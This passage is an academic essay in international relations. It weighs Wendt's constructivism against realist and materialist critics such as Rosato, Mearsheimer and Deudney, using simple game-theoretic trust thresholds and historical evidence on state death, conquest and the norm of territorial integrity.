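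Rosato denies that institutions reveal intentions. He writes that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations did not require explicit renunciations of force and did not allow penalties for breaking the rules. This is too strong, at least for the United Nations, whose Charter obliges members to refrain from the threat or use of force. The Security Council can also impose sanctions, though each permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. Rosato is more convincing when he says that nobody can make powerful states keep the rules they wrote. But he is criticising evidence from membership of organisations, whereas Wendt relies mainly on states' record of respecting or threatening each other's existence.

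Rosato and Wendt are also partly discussing different dangers. Rosato asks whether a great power can be confident that another will not threaten or use force. Rivals in Wendt's sense lack that confidence, but they expect to survive. The United States may be unable to tell whether China would fight over an island, yet have little fear that China means to eliminate it as a state. Wendt's reply therefore leaves the first steps of the realist argument largely intact and mainly weakens the last step, because most mistakes about a rival are not fatal.

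A different criticism concerns the weight Mearsheimer gives to survival. In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that the assumption about uncertainty is, depending on the reading, either untenable or too weak to support the conclusions. He attributes this problem to a hidden premise that national survival is an absolute goal. If it were, even a tiny risk of destruction would outweigh any benefit. But governments accept some risk to their security to pay for schools and pensions, which suggests that they weigh survival against other goals.

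### How much trust is enough?

How sure a state has to be of another's intentions depends on what it stands to gain and lose. In an invented example, two states share a border, and each decides whether to leave it lightly guarded (cooperate) or to mass troops there (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 4 points. If both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains more by cooperating with a cooperative partner than by exploiting it, so only fear that the other will defect could stop either from cooperating.

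Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to the other cooperating. If the first state cooperates, it can expect 4*p* points. If it defects, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Cooperating is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least two-thirds. The state can therefore sensibly cooperate even if it thinks there is almost a one-in-three chance that the other will defect.

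If the states are instead rivals in a Lockean culture, the exploited state loses a province but keeps its independence, so its payoff is 1 instead of 0. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls to one half. If being exploited is worse than in the first case, the threshold rises. If *S* is the exploited state's payoff, the general condition for cooperating is *p* ≥ (2 − *S*)/(3 − *S*).

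| What being exploited pays | Probability of cooperation needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (loss of a province) | 50% |
| 0 | 67% |
| −7 | 90% |
| −97 (the end of the state) | 99% |

The example follows the reasoning of Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, a study of how one state's efforts to protect itself can make others less safe. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when mutual hostility would do them great harm, and when each expects the other to cooperate. He also expected the security dilemma to ease when defence has the advantage over attack. A mountain range can thus have some of the same effect as a norm against conquest, because both reduce what a state loses by trusting the wrong neighbour.

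A Lockean culture can give states reason to expect others to cooperate, which raises *p*, and can limit the damage if that expectation is wrong, which lowers the threshold. As long as the possible loss is finite, some level of trust short of certainty is enough, so Wendt is right that Mearsheimer's third assumption does not by itself lead to worst-case planning.

But the lower threshold depends on the state's belief that whoever exploits it will take only a province. Suppose the state thinks there is a 98 percent chance of this and a 2 percent chance that the exploiter is an enemy who will destroy it, for a payoff of −97. The average payoff from being exploited is then about −1, and the threshold rises from one half to about three-quarters. This small doubt about the culture raises the threshold by more than the culture had lowered it.

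Shared knowledge also matters because a peaceful state may fear that another peaceful state is afraid of it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) models three sources of conflict. A state may be unsure what its adversary wants or can do, may not see clearly what its adversary has done, or may be wrong about what its adversary believes. In the border example, a peaceful state that is sure its neighbour is also peaceful may still mass troops if it thinks the neighbour doubts this and is about to mass its own. Better intelligence about the neighbour's aims would not solve this problem, but a culture in Wendt's sense might, because each state would know that the other expects restraint.

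### Signals that an aggressor would not send

Peaceful states can sometimes prove that they are peaceful through costly signals, which are gestures that involve a real sacrifice or risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines when this is possible, without assuming that states come to care about each other. A signal works if trustworthy states are willing to take larger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. A friendly speech reveals little because any state can make one, but giving up weapons can reveal more if an aggressor would refuse to do the same.

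Suppose that, in the border example, a state can win its neighbour's trust by making a gesture that means giving up 1.5 points. For a peaceful state, that trust is worth 2 points, the difference between mutual hostility and mutual cooperation. An aggressive state intends to exploit the neighbour, so the trust is worth only 1 point to it, the difference between 2 and 3. A peaceful state therefore gains by making the gesture, while an aggressive state loses. The neighbour can then take the gesture as good evidence of peaceful intentions, even though the sender's thoughts remain private.

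Rosato doubts that great powers will send such signals. Large arms cuts may leave a state vulnerable or make it look weak, and he says that great powers have rarely made them. Showing good faith by buying only defensive weapons is also difficult, since the states at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. These practical difficulties are serious, but a signal has to be risky to be convincing, so its risk cannot be the whole objection. Gorbachev's cuts show that a great power will sometimes accept that risk.

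Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), argues that even states on friendly terms were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and kept competing for security. Its cases include Britain and the United States during their rapprochement of 1895 to 1906, and the superpowers from 1985 to 1990. This is good evidence that trust did not precede reconciliation. It is weaker evidence that trust cannot develop, because states that are only beginning to reconcile are likely to have doubts, and Britain and the United States have not fought each other since.

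In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes had people play Kydd's model in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. People can evidently use costly signals in this way, but laboratory players risk far less by trusting the wrong partner than states do.

Signals become less reliable as the gain from betrayal grows. If exploiting the neighbour meant conquering it permanently, and this was worth 10 points to the aggressor instead of 3, the aggressor would gain 8 by being trusted. A peaceful state would still gain only 2, so the aggressor would also be willing to make any gesture that the peaceful state would make. A signal could then distinguish them only if it set the aggressor back much more than the peaceful state, for example by destroying the weapons needed for a surprise attack. The neighbour would also have to be able to verify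 that the weapons were gone.

### When one mistake is the last

Wendt's account of how states learn to trust each other assumes that they survive their mistakes. A state that loses a province to a neighbour can trust that neighbour less in future, but a state that loses its independence cannot use what it has learned. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a repeated game in which states learn gradually about each other, but in their model two states can spiral into conflict or become trapped in it.

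Wendt himself gives an example of such a mistake, though he uses it to show that people can suffer for holding false beliefs. He says that Montezuma took the Spanish for gods, with disastrous consequences. Historians have since cast doubt on the story, but it illustrates the realist worry that a single error about a newcomer's intentions could end a state. The Aztecs could not have learned what the Spanish wanted from their experience of their neighbours.

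The danger accumulates over time. Suppose a trusted neighbour has a 1 percent chance each year of attacking and destroying a state. As Wendt would say, an attack in any given year is very unlikely, but the chance of one within fifty years is about 40 percent. Rosato's point about changing intentions is therefore strongest over long periods, and for actors that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed the change.

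But hostility can also be fatal, so preparing for the worst is not always the cautious choice. An arms race with a 2 percent annual chance of ending in a catastrophic war has about a 64 percent chance of doing so over fifty years, which makes it more dangerous than the neighbour in the last example. In the border example, if mutual defection is worth 1 instead of 2 and being exploited is still worth 0, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one half. If mutual defection is as bad as being exploited, cooperating is never the worse choice, however little the states trust each other. The realist advice is most convincing where a betrayal would destroy the state and an arms race would only be expensive.

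## The objection that material power sets the limits

How much a state loses by trusting the wrong neighbour depends on what the neighbour's army could do as well as on norms against conquest. Even if governments knew each other's intentions perfectly, the strong might still take whatever they wanted. Ronen Palan states the general objection to constructivism, which is that ideas are not the main force in the international system because material factors and interests override norms. He considers this criticism legitimate but not very illuminating. It is more useful to ask which parts of Wendt's theory depend on material conditions, since Wendt himself concedes quite a lot to the objection.

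### Rump materialism

Wendt calls his position "rump materialism". He thinks only a small part of what scholars call material power really is material, but that this part has effects whatever anyone believes. Weak states usually cannot conquer strong ones, even if their governments believe they can. The kind of weapon matters as well as the quantity. An army with tanks will usually defeat one with spears, and muskets can pierce chain mail but cannot fire across an ocean. Geography and natural resources also set limits. For example, the metals in an area affect which tools the people there can develop.

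People can loosen many of these material constraints by arming, inventing things or, one day, changing their own genes. Wendt leaves open how far this can go, but points out that people must still deal with the constraints of their own time. One of his examples is the Balinese who marched into Dutch machine guns.

The other material factor is human nature. Wendt lists five needs, in roughly descending order of importance: physical security, stable expectations about the world, contact with other people, self-esteem, and growth. These needs explain why people act but little of what they do, since one person may seek self-esteem through conquest and another through charity. Wendt describes interests as beliefs about how to meet needs. Two governments whose citizens have the same need for safety can therefore have opposite interests, if one believes safety comes from empire and the other believes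 it comes from good neighbours.

Wendt can therefore concede that material power sets limits and still hold that ideas usually matter more. Germany has a stronger army than Denmark, which limits what Denmark could do in a war between them. But the limit is irrelevant if neither government could contemplate such a war. Wendt claims that power has the effects it does because of what people want it for, and that what they want depends mostly on ideas. He does not claim that ideas prevail over power when the two conflict.

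The example is sound, but Denmark's safety depends much more on what German leaders think than Germany's does on what Danish leaders think. The German army could stop a Danish attack, whereas Denmark would need outside help to stop a German one. Ideas still matter when power is unequal, but the stronger side's ideas matter far more than the weaker side's.

### Enmity between equals

States can come to value their enmity, and so see a Hobbesian culture as legitimate, only if neither can destroy the other. This part of Wendt's theory therefore depends on a material condition, such as a balance of power or inadequate weapons, which is a significant concession.

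In the 2003 article, Wendt describes two ways a struggle between a pair of hostile states can end. If one is much stronger, it conquers the other. If they are about equal, they keep fighting or preparing to fight until one gains the upper hand or they wear each other out and agree to recognise each other. He suggests that exhaustion followed by mutual recognition is a simplified picture of what led to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

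He sets no such condition on rivalry or friendship. This is consistent, because a rival or friend may be able to destroy the other without wanting to. But on this account, the equals moved from enmity to rivalry because they could hurt each other. A state strong enough to win outright never reaches the point where recognition looks like the better option. Weak states may still benefit from a norm that stronger states have worked out among themselves, as long as the stronger states agree that it covers weak ones too.

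### The ability to afford not to learn

In Wendt's model, inequality also affects how states learn from each other, because the stronger side usually has more influence over what both come to believe. Wendt quotes the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who described power as "the ability to afford not to learn". When a neighbour does not behave as expected, a state can revise its idea of the neighbour or ignore the evidence. It risks little by ignoring the evidence if the neighbour can do nothing about it.

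Suppose that officials in a large state think of a small neighbour as a province with its own flag. The neighbour's diplomats object and stay away from meetings. If the large state needs the neighbour's port, its officials will probably learn to treat the diplomats with more respect. If it needs nothing from the neighbour, they can keep their old idea for a century without suffering for the mistake. Similar ignorance would harm the small state, so its leaders have to know exactly how the large state sees them, and its people may begin to see themselves that way.

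Wendt adds that what counts as power depends on the situation. Nuclear weapons, for example, may be of little use to a state that wants others to accept it as a trading partner. He also argues that power can spread friendship, because a strong state that treats weak ones as friends will change them more than they could change it by doing the same. He concludes that relationships between states depend less on power than on what states use it for.

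Even if he is right, the strong state's purposes still need a source. Reflected appraisals will have little effect on an actor that need not care how others see it. Wendt acknowledges this when he weights each party's influence by power and dependence. A strong actor may learn restraint from its own society or from other strong actors, but in his model it has little reason to learn restraint from the weak.

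### Deudney on the reach of violence

Daniel Deudney gives material conditions a larger role. He set out his theory in several articles and in the book *Bounding Power* (2007), which Charles Kupchan (2007) described in a review as a synthesis of traditional international relations theory with the logic of republican politics. Deudney starts from the proposition that people are insecure when nothing restrains violent power and secure when something does. The restraint may be material, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons. Where material conditions do not provide restraint, people have to create it through politics.

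The political arrangements that people need for their security therefore depend on how much harm they can do to each other, and over what distance. Groups that can barely reach each other can manage without a common government, but groups that can easily kill each other need one. Hobbes used this reasoning to justify the state, but he thought that states were harder to destroy than people and could tolerate anarchy. Deudney argues that technology has removed this difference. Wendt reports that Deudney compares states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs, whose shells break easily under a determined attack. If no state on its own can protect its people from missiles, security has to be organised on a larger scale, and eventually a global one.

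Deudney thinks a government that nobody can restrain also endangers the people under it, so he does not regard unlimited central power as the solution. In an interview with Theory Talks (*Theory Talk #60*), he says part of the history of globalisation is the spread of domination and predation over larger areas, and another part is the growth of interdependence. The title of his book refers both to how destructive power keeps bounding upwards and to the need to put bounds on it.

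Wendt held in 1999 that the same weapons are compatible with enmity, rivalry or friendship, and that what they mean to states depends largely on the culture. Deudney holds that the weapons determine which arrangements can protect anyone. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Deudney is explaining what would work and accepts that states may not adopt it. Wendt may be right about why a government keeps an arrangement that no longer protects its people. They differ more clearly over friendship under anarchy. Wendt thinks that states can be safe from friends who keep their weapons and have no government above them. Deudney's reasoning suggests that, unless institutions make restraint binding, this safety is precarious when a change of mind could kill millions within an hour.

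Wendt accepts much of Deudney's argument but gives two reasons why it does not show that a world state is inevitable. First, as the philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out, a state that starts a nuclear war cannot expect to survive the retaliation. Deterrence therefore makes anarchy safer for states than it is for individuals, so states may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Second, Hobbes was telling people to obey a state that already existed. People who distrust each other may be unable to create one, even if all of them would be better off under it. Wendt concludes that states also have to change how they see themselves.

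Deudney's reasoning leads to shared institutions only if each side can do the other serious harm. When military technology develops unevenly, strong states can more easily expand by conquering weak ones, as European states did with gunpowder and artillery.

### A strong actor and a weak one

An invented example shows how material losses and concern for the weak can substitute for each other. A strong actor can respect a weak one, which gives each 3 points, or take everything, which gives the strong actor 5 and the weak one 0. Let *r* be what the strong actor loses through the weak one's resistance or through the loss of its labour, trade or goodwill. Let *w* be the weight the strong actor puts on the weak one's welfare, where 0 means indifference and 1 means it values the weak one's points as much as its own.

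The strong actor values respect at 3 + 3*w* and taking everything at 5 − *r*, so it chooses respect when 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5 − *r*, which simplifies to 3*w* + *r* ≥ 2.

| Cost of the weak actor's resistance or loss (*r*) | Concern needed for respect (*w*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 2 or more | 0 |

If the weak actor can inflict a loss of 2, even a strong actor that is indifferent to its welfare will respect it. If it can inflict no loss, the strong actor will respect it only if it values the weak actor's welfare at least two-thirds as much as its own. This is demanding, since Wendt himself thinks states rarely identify with each other completely.

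A strong actor with a *w* of 0.2 will respect the weak one as long as *r* is at least 1.4. If *r* falls slowly from 3 to 1.5, its behaviour will not change. If *r* then falls to 1.3, it will take everything, although it cares about the weak actor as much as before. The norm was never strong enough to hold without the cost, but people who had watched the long peace might conclude that it had collapsed.

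The strong actor might also refrain because it thinks that taking would be wrong, whatever it feels about the weak actor's welfare. This is closer to Wendt's Lockean culture, in which states respect a right without having to be friends. If the strong actor counts breaking the norm as a loss of *n* points, the condition becomes 3*w* + *r* + *n* ≥ 2. A firmly held norm can then protect a weak actor that the strong actor neither likes nor needs. Deudney's theory mainly concerns *r*, whereas Wendt expects *w* and *n* to account for most of the restraint in a culture that states regard as legitimate.

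The choice between respecting the weak and taking everything also leaves out taking only some of it. Suppose that the strong actor can demand a tribute that leaves it with 4.5 points and the weak one with 1. The weak actor would rather pay than fight to the death, because 1 is better than nothing, so even if it could impose a cost of 2 by fighting, this would not protect it from the demand. An indifferent strong actor would choose tribute over both respect and conquest. To prefer respect to tribute, it would need a *w* of at least 0.75. The power to resist may therefore save the weak from destruction without preventing their exploitation.

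### Recognition

The best reply to the materialist is that the strong may need something from the weak that they cannot take by force. If so, *r* can be above zero even when the weak have no soldiers, goods or useful labour. Wendt suggests that the strong need recognition. The dissatisfied master in his argument comes from Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), where two people fight for each other's recognition until the one who fears death more gives in and becomes the other's servant.

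Wendt argues that being a self at all depends on recognition by others, much as a person cannot be a teacher without students who accept her as one. Recognising someone means accepting limits on how one may treat them, and owing them reasons for going beyond those limits. He distinguishes "thin" recognition, the legal standing of an independent person or state, from "thick" recognition, respect for what makes someone special, such as virtue or great-power status. Everyone can have thin recognition equally, but the pursuit of thick recognition has no natural end.

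Mutual recognition can also give states a common identity. When European states accepted each other's sovereignty in 1648, each gained rights that it could have only as a member of the group. Wendt thinks this gave them at least a rudimentary sense of "we" and made them willing to defend their rules against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. He also denies that survival always comes first, since people risk their lives in wars and revolutions partly to gain recognition.

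This supports the claim that people have aims conquest cannot satisfy, but it doesn't show that the strong need recognition from the weak in particular.

### Would the recognition of equals be enough?

The objection that slaveholders had one another's esteem applies to strong actors generally. Hegel's own premise strengthens it, because the less the strong think of the weak, the more they will look to their equals for esteem. The strong could raise the weak until their opinion counted, but they have little reason to do so while they can get esteem from their equals.

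Some identities of the strong do depend on the weak. A protector needs someone to protect and a landlord needs tenants, and other protectors and landlords cannot fill those roles. But these identities also require the weak to remain subordinate, since a master who frees his slaves is no longer a master. This need gives the strong a reason to keep the weak alive, but not to treat them as equals.

Hegel's argument should work best for an actor that has no equals to turn to. Wendt considers one such actor, the world state he expects, which would have nobody outside it. He answers that its members would recognise it, and that it could also define itself against its past, as Germany today defines itself partly by its difference from the Nazi state. He admits that the past cannot literally recognise anyone, but calls this comparison a functional equivalent of recognition. His answer weakens his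 case against domination, because a conqueror could also sustain his identity partly by comparing himself with his past, and would then depend less on the people he has conquered.

A strong actor's equals can also help the weak, however. They may admire it only if it treats the weak decently, so it loses standing with them if it doesn't. This seems a more promising source of restraint than the master's private dissatisfaction, because it works even if the strong actor has no respect for the weak. But the strong actor must care what its equals think, and they must themselves hold the norm of decent treatment, since recognition from equals who admire conquest will encourage it.

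Hegel's text may also be less hopeful than this use of it suggests. Canivez, in *Pathologies of Recognition*, argues that for Hegel power relations contaminate every form of recognition between individuals, not only the one between master and servant. He gives more weight to recognition between citizens and the state, and asks under what conditions citizens can see the state as their own. On this reading, the desire for recognition is unlikely to correct an imbalance of power without help from institutions.

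### Attachment to a stable sense of self

A strong actor might also need the weak to know who it is. Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, argues that states seek ontological security, a stable sense of self, as well as physical security. She begins with individuals, who face more dangers than they could possibly think about and would be unable to act if they tried. Routines let them act without considering most of these dangers. Because many routines involve other people, a person's sense of self comes to depend on particular relationships, and losing one of them can be deeply unsettling.

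People can therefore become attached to relationships that harm them. Mitzen suggests this may be one reason a battered wife resists leaving her husband, since the marriage at least gives her a sense of who she is. States may likewise prefer a familiar conflict to uncertainty about themselves and their opponent. Mitzen illustrates this with the Cold War and Israeli-Palestinian relations after the Oslo agreement, but does not present either as a test of the theory. Some actors hold their routines flexibly enough to learn from a surprise, such as a generous act by a rival, while others cling to their routines even when doing so endangers them.

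One can doubt that a state has a self to protect. Mitzen replies that it is no more obvious that a state has a body. East Germany, for example, ceased to exist in 1990 without its citizens dying. She also argues that citizens are attached to a national identity, which routines with other countries help keep distinct, so states act at least as if they wanted ontological security. She thinks this would help explain why American leaders as different as Kennedy and Reagan reacted to Soviet actions with similar distrust.

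If Mitzen is right, a strong state might not want a weak neighbour to disappear, even if it could do without the neighbour's goods and had nothing to fear from its army. But the theory implies only limited protection for weak states. Only routines with significant others matter, and a strong state may not regard a weak one as significant. If it does, it could as easily be attached to bullying the neighbour as to helping it. Mitzen also treats the need as a constant, which cannot by itself explain why one strong state dominates its neighbours and another leaves them alone. Research has grown a great deal since, but Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, wrote that it seemed to have reached an impasse.

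### Why Wendt expects a world state

Wendt also argues that the struggle for recognition will eventually produce a world state, which he guesses will take between 100 and 200 years. By a world state he means a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. States would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, defend each other against any attack, and accept binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own armies and much of their autonomy, and there need not be a single leader.

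Wendt argues that every earlier arrangement leaves someone without secure recognition. Enemies grant none, and rivals grant it to states but not to the people who die in their wars. Those people become less willing to fight once their country's existence is no longer at stake. Even in a system of collective security, each state keeps the right to change its mind about the others and attack them. Wendt thinks recognition is not secure while it depends on the goodwill of whoever grants it, so the weak will keep pressing for an enforceable right.

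Hegel did not draw this conclusion. He expected states to remain separate and war between them to remain legitimate. Wendt departs from him largely because of weapons. Wendt argues that states that distrust each other compete for better technology, whereas Deudney thinks changes in technology mostly come from outside the system of states. In Wendt's account, this competition makes war more destructive, which makes it harder for any state to remain self-sufficient. His theory of recognition therefore also relies partly on material pressure.

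Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little besides death is beyond the power of human choice. According to Shannon, Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it, and by calling a world state inevitable he draws attention away from the conditions that might make one possible. Wendt had anticipated part of this objection. He held that people's choices affect the route and the speed, and that setbacks are possible, but that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable in the long run. However, the instability of an arrangement does not show what will replace it. States might alternate between rivalry and collective security for as long as they exist.

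*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) described world government as returning to mainstream scholarship, with some writers imagining a formal world state and others a much looser system. Wendt (2015) revisited his own argument in a talk at Hiram College.

Wendt acknowledges that the great powers are the hardest case for his theory. They are less vulnerable than other states, can treat those states more or less as they like, and would have to give up real privileges under a common authority. In a phrase that recalls Deutsch, he says that they can afford not to learn, at least in the short run. He expects this to change as destructive weapons spread to small states and groups, and gives North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples. Small and middle powers may also unite to balance the great ones. He argues that rational great powers facing growing threats should accept a common authority.

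Even if the great powers should accept a common authority, it is not inevitable that they will. More importantly, Wendt's reply depends on the weak becoming able to hurt the strong. In the invented example, the spread of weapons raises *r* and can lead to respect even if *w* and *n* stay at zero. If the great powers could keep such weapons out of other hands, or defend themselves against them, they would lose the most concrete reason he gives them to accept a common authority. They might still feel the dissatisfaction that Hegel attributed to the master, but they could keep ignoring it as long as they had each other's esteem.

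## What the historical record shows about restraint toward the weak

Strong states could safely ignore weak ones long before nuclear weapons, so history offers some evidence of how they treat states that can do little to them. The most useful cases are those where a strong state could have taken something, knew it would gain by doing so, and still refused, but these are rare. Most of the evidence concerns which states survived, and their survival usually has several possible explanations.

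### Recognition and survival

In *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*, the sociologist David Strang (1991) studied what happened to political units from 1415, when Portugal seized Ceuta in North Africa, until the late twentieth century. He compared states that the Western powers recognised as sovereign, dependencies of those states, and units that the West did not recognise. Recognised states were much less likely than unrecognised units to become colonies, and much less likely than dependencies to merge or dissolve. Strang thought the balance of power could not easily explain these differences, and attributed them to membership of a community whose members recognised each other.

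Wendt regards the survival of weak states as some of the strongest evidence that Lockean and Hobbesian systems differ. Singapore and Monaco are much weaker, relative to the powers around them, than the Aztec and Inca empires were, yet they flourish. He concludes that such states survive because those that could conquer them choose not to.

But Western governments did not recognise states at random. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Italy recognised its independence later that year. Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923, but Italy still conquered it in 1935–36. If governments tend to recognise states that are hard to conquer, recognised states will survive more often even if recognition does nothing to protect them. This probably explains part of Strang's result, though it cannot explain Monaco's survival.

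In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the deaths of recognised states since 1816. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Using event history analysis, a statistical method for estimating how circumstances change the risk of an event over time, she found that states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival feared that the other would take the state in between, and neither could convincingly promise to leave it alone. A rival might therefore conquer a weak neighbour it did not particularly want.

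In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) reports that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. After 1945, violent state death almost stopped.

Fazal also found that some forms of recognition protected states better than others. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers died more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian rulers took these treaties as recognition of their statehood. But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there, a slight that often preceded an invasion.

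These death rates depend on which political units count as states. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths built a dataset that includes the African and Asian states missing from older registers. Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025), a short account of their book, reports that there were more states in 1825 than today, and that European colonialism destroyed them on a massive scale. Some of these states had clear borders and central governments. In others, as the Asian Review of Books explains, a ruler's authority faded with distance from the capital and could overlap with a neighbour's. Older registers understate how dangerous the nineteenth century was for weak states because they leave out many of the states that were destroyed.

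### Fewer conquests, smaller seizures

A state can survive and still lose land. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, Zacher (2001) studied the norm against using force to change borders between states. He listed territorial wars since 1648 and recorded how many redistributed territory. The last two columns below are calculated from his counts.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share | Redistributions per year |
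|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 0.23 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.24 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 0.57 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.22 |

The share of conflicts that redistributed territory fell sharply after 1945. The number of such conflicts per year also fell, but only to about its level before the First World War. Since the number of recognised states had roughly tripled, the risk to each was much lower. However, if Butcher and Griffiths are right about how many states existed in 1825, part of this drop in risk may come from counting a larger share of the world's states than before.

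Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, uses new data on attempts at conquest. He agrees that attempts to take whole states became rare, but finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than scholars had recognised. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, it has more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, a tactic known as a fait accompli. States using this tactic increasingly chose places with few people and no garrison. Seizures of this kind have not declined, so Altman concludes that states restrain themselves from aggression likely to lead to war, rather than from taking territory. He regards the change in conquest as a symptom of war's decline, not its cause.

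His book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026). It also reports that miscalculated seizures sparked many of the wars since 1945. The land is often worth little. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that actors often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and traces many attempts to officers hoping to advance their careers.

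Altman's findings are a bigger problem for Zacher than for Wendt, who would expect rivals in a Lockean culture to make small seizures of land. But Altman gives a reason to doubt that the culture is what holds states back. If they avoid large conquests only because those lead to war, they may be acting out of self-interest. Weakness also attracts aggressors when they prefer land that nobody defends.

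### Nuclear weapons, American power and the price of conquest

Wendt could attribute the decline of conquest to a norm that states had internalised, but Zacher thought states had backed the norm more for practical reasons than for moral ones. In the industrial countries, the main practical reason was fear that an attempt to change borders would start a major war.

The wording of the norm was certainly not enough to restrain states. The Covenant of the League of Nations promised to protect territorial integrity in 1919, and the Kellogg-Briand Pact renounced war in 1928, yet the years from 1918 to 1945 have the highest share of successful territorial redistributions in Zacher's table. The United Nations Charter repeated much the same promise in 1945, and this time states mostly kept it, so something besides the wording must have changed.

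Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible explanation for restraint, since they made war between great powers far more dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds mixed support for the broader idea that war becomes more likely when attackers have the advantage, but treats the nuclear revolution as evidence for it. Nuclear weapons explain little of the restraint between the many neighbours that had neither a bomb nor a nuclear protector. African states, for example, have rarely tried to conquer one another. Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, said in 2022 that "we would settle for the borders that we inherited". Most African governments were themselves vulnerable, because they had borders that a neighbour could dispute, so each had something to lose if others began redrawing theirs.

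Fazal attributes the norm against conquest mainly to American power. She argues that the United States imposed it on other states after the Second World War because it considered stable borders essential to global order. The best example is the American-led coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991. If she is right, the Lockean culture rested partly on what Wendt calls force. Fazal warned in 2007 that conquest could return if American power or preferences changed.

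But American power can't explain why the United States stopped annexing its weak neighbours. Fazal notes that by Woodrow Wilson's presidency the country had finished expanding west and no longer had clear ambitions for more land. It could support a norm against conquest without giving up much. This is also a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from its restraint toward the Bahamas.

States may also have conquered less because conquest became less profitable. As trade grew, a country could buy resources that it would once have had to seize. The argument is weaker for conquests of modern industrial economies. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* found that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror could extract a great deal from such economies, as Nazi Germany did in occupied Western Europe.

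All of these changes came at about the same time as the stronger norm, as did the memory of the Second World War, so the record since 1945 cannot show how much protection the norm would give by itself. In Fazal's own account, some states refrain from conquest because they have no territorial ambitions, and others because they find conquest inconceivable, value stability or fear punishment.

Protecting a state also does not necessarily protect the people in it. Boaz Atzili showed that when borders are secure, the rulers of weak states do not have to defend them. In Zaire, Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. The norm also did not prevent strong states from replacing other states' governments. The Soviet Union did so in Hungary in 1956 without taking any Hungarian land, and the United States did so in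 Afghanistan and Iraq. Fazal counts the two American invasions as violent state deaths, although neither country's borders changed.

### The standard of civilisation

In the nineteenth century, European powers showed restraint toward each other while conquering much of the rest of the world. They justified the difference with a "standard of civilisation", under which only societies that met European expectations of law and government could claim full sovereign rights. The English jurist W. E. Hall described international law as "a product of the special civilisation of modern Europe". States outside that civilisation had to join the system formally, with the consent of at least some existing members. John Stuart Mill thought that no treatment of a "barbarous people" could violate the law of nations.

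*Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) shows strong restraint among European states, which never conquered territory from each other's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914. In Kalevi Holsti's list of wars, competition for colonies was an issue in 4 of 29 wars between European powers from 1715 to 1814, but in none of 18 over the next century. These numbers are small enough that, if the earlier rate had continued, there would still have been about a 7 percent chance of seeing none. But Goettlich notes that Holsti's list leaves out some eighteenth-century colonial fighting, so the real change was probably larger.

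Goettlich examined the moments when the restraint came closest to failing. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh. Britain had promised to defend Afghanistan, and the two empires came close to war, but their joint boundary commission kept working. Russia kept Panjdeh and gave up another piece of land that had not been in dispute. In 1898 a small French expedition and a much larger Anglo-Egyptian force met at Fashoda on the Nile. Before France withdrew, the British and French governments both argued at length that the law was on their side, which suggests they thought the law mattered.

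Fashoda is weak evidence for legitimacy as a motive, because France backed down when it was not ready to fight. Comparing the Ottoman Empire with Belgium provides better evidence. In 1856 the great powers formally committed themselves to the Ottoman Empire's territorial integrity, but over the century they and their neighbours repeatedly took its land, and Italy conquered Tripolitania in 1911. Belgium was a much smaller power, yet its colonies remained safe. Goettlich argues that the difference was status, because Europeans regarded Belgium as civilised but not the Ottoman Empire, largely because it was Muslim. Belgium's colonies may also have been safe partly because rival powers each preferred that a small state own them rather than a large one. Even so, strength clearly did not determine whose territory was safe.

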